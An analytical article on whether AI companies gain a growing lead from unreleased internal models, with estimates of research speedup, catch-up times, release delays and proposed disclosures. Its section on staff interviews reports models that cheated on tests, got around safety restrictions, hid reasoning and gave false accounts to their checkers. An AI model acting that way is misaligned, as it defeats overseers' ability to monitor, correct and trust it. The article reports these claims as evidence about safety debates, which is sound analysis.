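| Gained each month | Lost each month | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | Halves in about 23 months |
| 8% | 8% | Stays the same |
| 10% | 8% | Doubles in about 35 months |
| 8% | 5% | Doubles in about 23 months |
| 15% | 5% | Doubles in about 7 months |

The gain, g, is how much more the company benefits from its private models than its rival does from its own. If both companies' models speed up research equally, g is zero, however fast each company is moving.

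The gain may also change as models improve. Suppose it starts at 5% a month and rises by half a percentage point each month, while the loss stays at 8%. The lead shrinks by 10% in the first six months, returns to its original size by month 13, and after two years is 89% larger than at the start. Someone who measured the lead only during the first six months would conclude that it was shrinking.

### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

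Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. If the 26% took no human time and nothing else changed, staff would finish the same amount of work 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because experiments still wait for computing power.

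METR tried to measure the result directly during its eleven weeks at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one.

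The doubling is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the test results give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their recorded scores, which would make later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Under either explanation, the doubling does not measure how fast Anthropic is pulling ahead of its rivals.

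In August, Anthropic publicly announced that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just under two and conceded that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. A rival or regulator who relied on the public wording could have thought the effect was much smaller.

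In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The evidence that AI speeds up Anthropic's work is therefore fairly good. But g is positive only if AI helps Anthropic more than it helps OpenAI or Google, and no published evidence establishes that it does.

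OpenAI has accelerated too. In November 2026 it published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

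A sevenfold change in loss doesn't mean a sevenfold change in ability, because loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but also scored lower on a broad index of ability (137 against 149).

### How quickly rivals catch up

The latest comparisons put the followers between a few weeks and a few months behind:

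| Leader | Follower | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed models | Best downloadable models | 4 months, or 8 points, on average in 2026 |
| Mythos Preview, in simulated attacks on a network | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Less than a month |
| Mythos Preview, in building browser exploits | GLM 5.3, a downloadable Chinese model | 4 months after partners got Mythos |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.2, on the company's own index | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 3 points |

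These delays imply that the lead from any single model shrinks by far more than 8% a month. If a rival matches a model in four months, the owner loses an average of a quarter of its original lead each month unless it builds something better. Leading companies stay ahead by replacing their models rather than protecting old ones.

These are mostly comparisons between models that outsiders could test. The actual lead may be smaller if a rival has a strong unreleased model, or larger if the leader has one.

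One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the output of a better one. This requires access to the better model, so a company can block it by keeping that model private. A company might also train a smaller model on its best model's output and sell only the smaller one, as one researcher predicted in the interview study described below. Rivals could then distil only the smaller model, and the gap between it and the best one would limit how much they could learn this way.

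Theft has no such limit, but none of the breaches described earlier gave a rival a copy of a leading company's best model. A successful thief would probably keep quiet, as the buyer of Trenchant's exploits did, so such a theft may have happened without becoming public.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded to OpenAI in an exchange about loss that OpenAI had started, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, sets out the main figures. It says that better algorithms, more than larger training runs, had driven recent gains in ability, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, which was less than outsiders had generally assumed. Employees can also carry methods to a competitor.

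Anthropic's lead may depend heavily on knowledge, which is easier to move than a data centre. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) concluded that monitoring large clusters of chips would do little to slow the spread of AI, since a smaller, unmonitored cluster might soon be enough for a dangerous model. A reply pointed out that a claim about "most" models leaves room for the strongest, such as Mythos, to have used more computing power.

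A thief with few chips might gain less from a stolen method than its owner does. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements are worthwhile only in large training runs. In one invented example, a technique multiplies the efficiency of a small run by 1.1 and that of a run 100,000 times larger by 4. Kaplan called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments even when the final training run is modest. Stolen methods would therefore help OpenAI or Google much more than a small laboratory.

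### How long models stay inside the company

Companies announce the day they release a model, but rarely the day their staff started using it. These are some of the known dates:

| Model | Inside the company | Public release | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | Six months before release | March 2023 | 6 months |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | From February 24, 2026 | June 9, 2026, as Fable 5 | 105 days |
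| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | By August 19, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | At least 15 days |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | By August 14, 2026 | None planned as of August | Not known |

The Mythos entry depends on what counts as a release. Fable 5 had the same pretraining loss as Mythos Preview, which suggests that Anthropic built both on the same base, but it came with extra safeguards. If Fable 5 counts as the release, the interval is 127 days, because the government's order took it off the market and the public had to wait until July 1. Anyone who needed the hacking abilities that Fable's safeguards block was still waiting then. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November models, in which anyone could use Fable but organisations had to apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions.

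OpenAI did something similar with Astra. It had slowed the release in August because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced the upcoming model, it planned to limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. A release can therefore close the gap in writing or coding while leaving it open in hacking.

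It can also be out of date almost immediately. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that on September 8, five days after Astra came out, OpenAI revealed that a stronger unreleased model had produced a proof for one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems.

Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release and that Model 2 was one of them. Its staff still used Model 2 heavily, and that use matters more to a private lead than whether Anthropic intended to release the model.

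The known delays before public release haven't grown steadily longer. Mythos reached the public, as Fable 5, in a little over half the time GPT-4 took. But AI progressed more in 105 days in 2026 than in 105 days in 2023. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. That difference equals a little over two months of progress at the pace Cotra and colleagues measured for 2026, or 16 months at the earlier pace.

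### How large the gap is

Kaplan's post also gave scores for three unreleased models on Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's index. They can be compared with models that Anthropic had released:

| 2026 | Unreleased model | Released model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 175.8 | Fable 5: 169.9 | 5.9 |
| September | 181.8 | Opus 5.5: 177.4 | 4.4 |
| November | 186.3 | Fable 5.2: 179.4 | 6.9 |

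The November model was the strongest in use inside Anthropic. It led Fable 5.2 by 6.9 points, more than the average of about 5 points that Brinton calculated for February to September. At the pace of Anthropic's releases between June and November, that lead is a little more than three and a half months of progress.

It is much harder to tell whether the gap is growing. It shrank by 25% from August to September, then grew by 25% a month from September to November. Over the whole period, it grew by about 5% a month, a rate that would double it in 13 months. Three data points are too few to choose between these rates.

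The apparent trend also depends on the release date used for Fable 5.1, which scored 174.6. 机器之心 lists it as an August model, while Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) is dated September. Counting it for August reduces that month's gap to 1.2 points and makes the series 1.2, 4.4 and 6.9, which looks like steady widening.

Another measure of the gap is how long the public waits for an equally good model. Opus 5.5 passed the August model in September, so that wait lasted two months at most. No Claude model on sale had matched the September model by December 4, at least nine weeks later. This weakly suggests that the wait is lengthening, although one delayed release could also explain it.

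The size of the November model's advantage did not surprise people who follow the scores. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, compared it to the step from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, and a commenter calculated in reply that a model continuing at that pace would have scored 185 by mid-November. Anthropic's private models seem to be about one product generation ahead of the public ones, as expected of a company that finishes each model some time before selling it. That lead doesn't appear to be widening quickly.

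None of this measures Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in unreleased models, because Anthropic doesn't know how OpenAI's unreleased model would score on the index. Its own unreleased model's score of 186.3 is 9.9 points above GPT-6.2 Astra's 176.4, but Astra is a released product. Anthropic also tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with the settings available to the public, which probably favors Claude. If OpenAI's unreleased model were as far ahead of Astra as Anthropic's is ahead of Fable 5.2, Anthropic would lead by 3 points in unreleased models, the same as its lead in released ones.

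A lead of that size is easy to lose. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If OpenAI kept improving by 2 points a month, the average pace implied by Epoch AI's figures, it would gain almost 3 points in that time. Anthropic could still improve its existing models through reinforcement learning during the delay.

### What staff told Axios

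In November 2026 Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. The story drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They described models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in tests, and said there was no technical solution for the most advanced ones. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

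The sources gave two main reasons. First, reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, so a more capable model gets better at passing them by cheating, including by getting around safety restrictions. Second, companies have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced models write down less of it, and some have given false accounts that would satisfy the people checking.

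OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. It said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to a recent model whose pretraining it had delayed to allow for more security.

Neither reply disputes that the companies have much stronger models than they sell. But the sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones, so the story is better evidence that the debate exists than of how many people hold each view. The story also did not quantify "far more powerful". Kaplan's figure for Anthropic, published ten days later, was 6.9 points, which is a real difference but hardly a different kind of technology.

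Some of the sources favoured keeping the best models inside the companies and selling products built with them. Between August and November, Anthropic's unreleased models improved by about 3.5 points a month. If that continued and the public got nothing better than Fable 5.2, the gap between unreleased and public models would reach about 28 points after six months, more than three times the average gap between closed and downloadable models. If OpenAI followed the same policy, both companies would move further ahead of the public without either gaining on the other.

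Several employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. The profit motive would tend to shrink the lead in unreleased models, because a company earns more from a model it sells than from one it keeps private.

### What researchers expected

A year earlier, researchers had disagreed about whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Of the 20 who clearly answered this question, 10 expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. Some of those six thought it would vary by company, or that companies would sell weaker versions.

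The most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a released model would help competitors. Limited computing power came up in ten interviews, since chips that are serving customers can't also run research. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. A company that believed this would lose money by selling the computing for much less than $1 million. The risk that others would copy or misuse the model came up in six interviews.

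On the other side, people in ten interviews raised companies' need for money. A startup founder argued that researchers overrate the chance of secrecy because they think about superintelligence, while companies have to raise perhaps another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. People in seven interviews raised government action, ranging from transparency rules to an FBI raid.

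Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. Some joined on the recommendation of earlier participants, who may have suggested people they knew to have strong views. Field and colleagues also used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The study is therefore a better guide to the arguments than to how many researchers in the field accept them.

Events in 2026 partly supported both camps. Anthropic used Mythos internally for months and kept Model 2 to itself, but it sold Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months of each other. The researchers who expected companies to sell restricted versions made the most accurate prediction.

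### What the companies could publish

The most useful missing number is OpenAI's score for its unreleased model on an index that also covers Anthropic's models. OpenAI could publish it in a day. Google would have to do the same for its own models, because otherwise we couldn't tell whether it is ahead of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Each company could also publish the date its staff first used a model for ordinary work, as Anthropic did for Mythos. A dozen such dates would let outsiders see whether the public's wait was getting longer, without revealing how any of the models worked.

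Estimates of how much a company gains from using its unreleased models are harder to share, because the evidence behind them could help competitors. But rivals catch up within months, so most of that evidence should soon lose its value, and a company could release it after a year. Davidson wants companies to publish data on how much their algorithmic improvements depend on the size of a training run, which would help outsiders judge whether AI research can keep accelerating without more chips.

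The rate of loss through distillation and theft may be the least known of all. Companies can count attempts to distil their models, and intelligence agencies may know of thefts that the companies missed. Both have reasons to stay silent, but they could publish yearly totals without naming victims or methods.

Nearly all the evidence currently depends on what companies choose to reveal. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, calls these disclosures patchy and argues for collecting such indicators systematically. State laws help less than they might because the main rules in California and New York apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic says most of the models it released in 2026 used less, and it has been asking lawmakers since June to lower the threshold to 10²⁵.

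Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to that of staff. Every few months, one team with access to both could run the same tests at the same settings on each company's best private model and publish only the difference in scores. This would reveal much less than the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.
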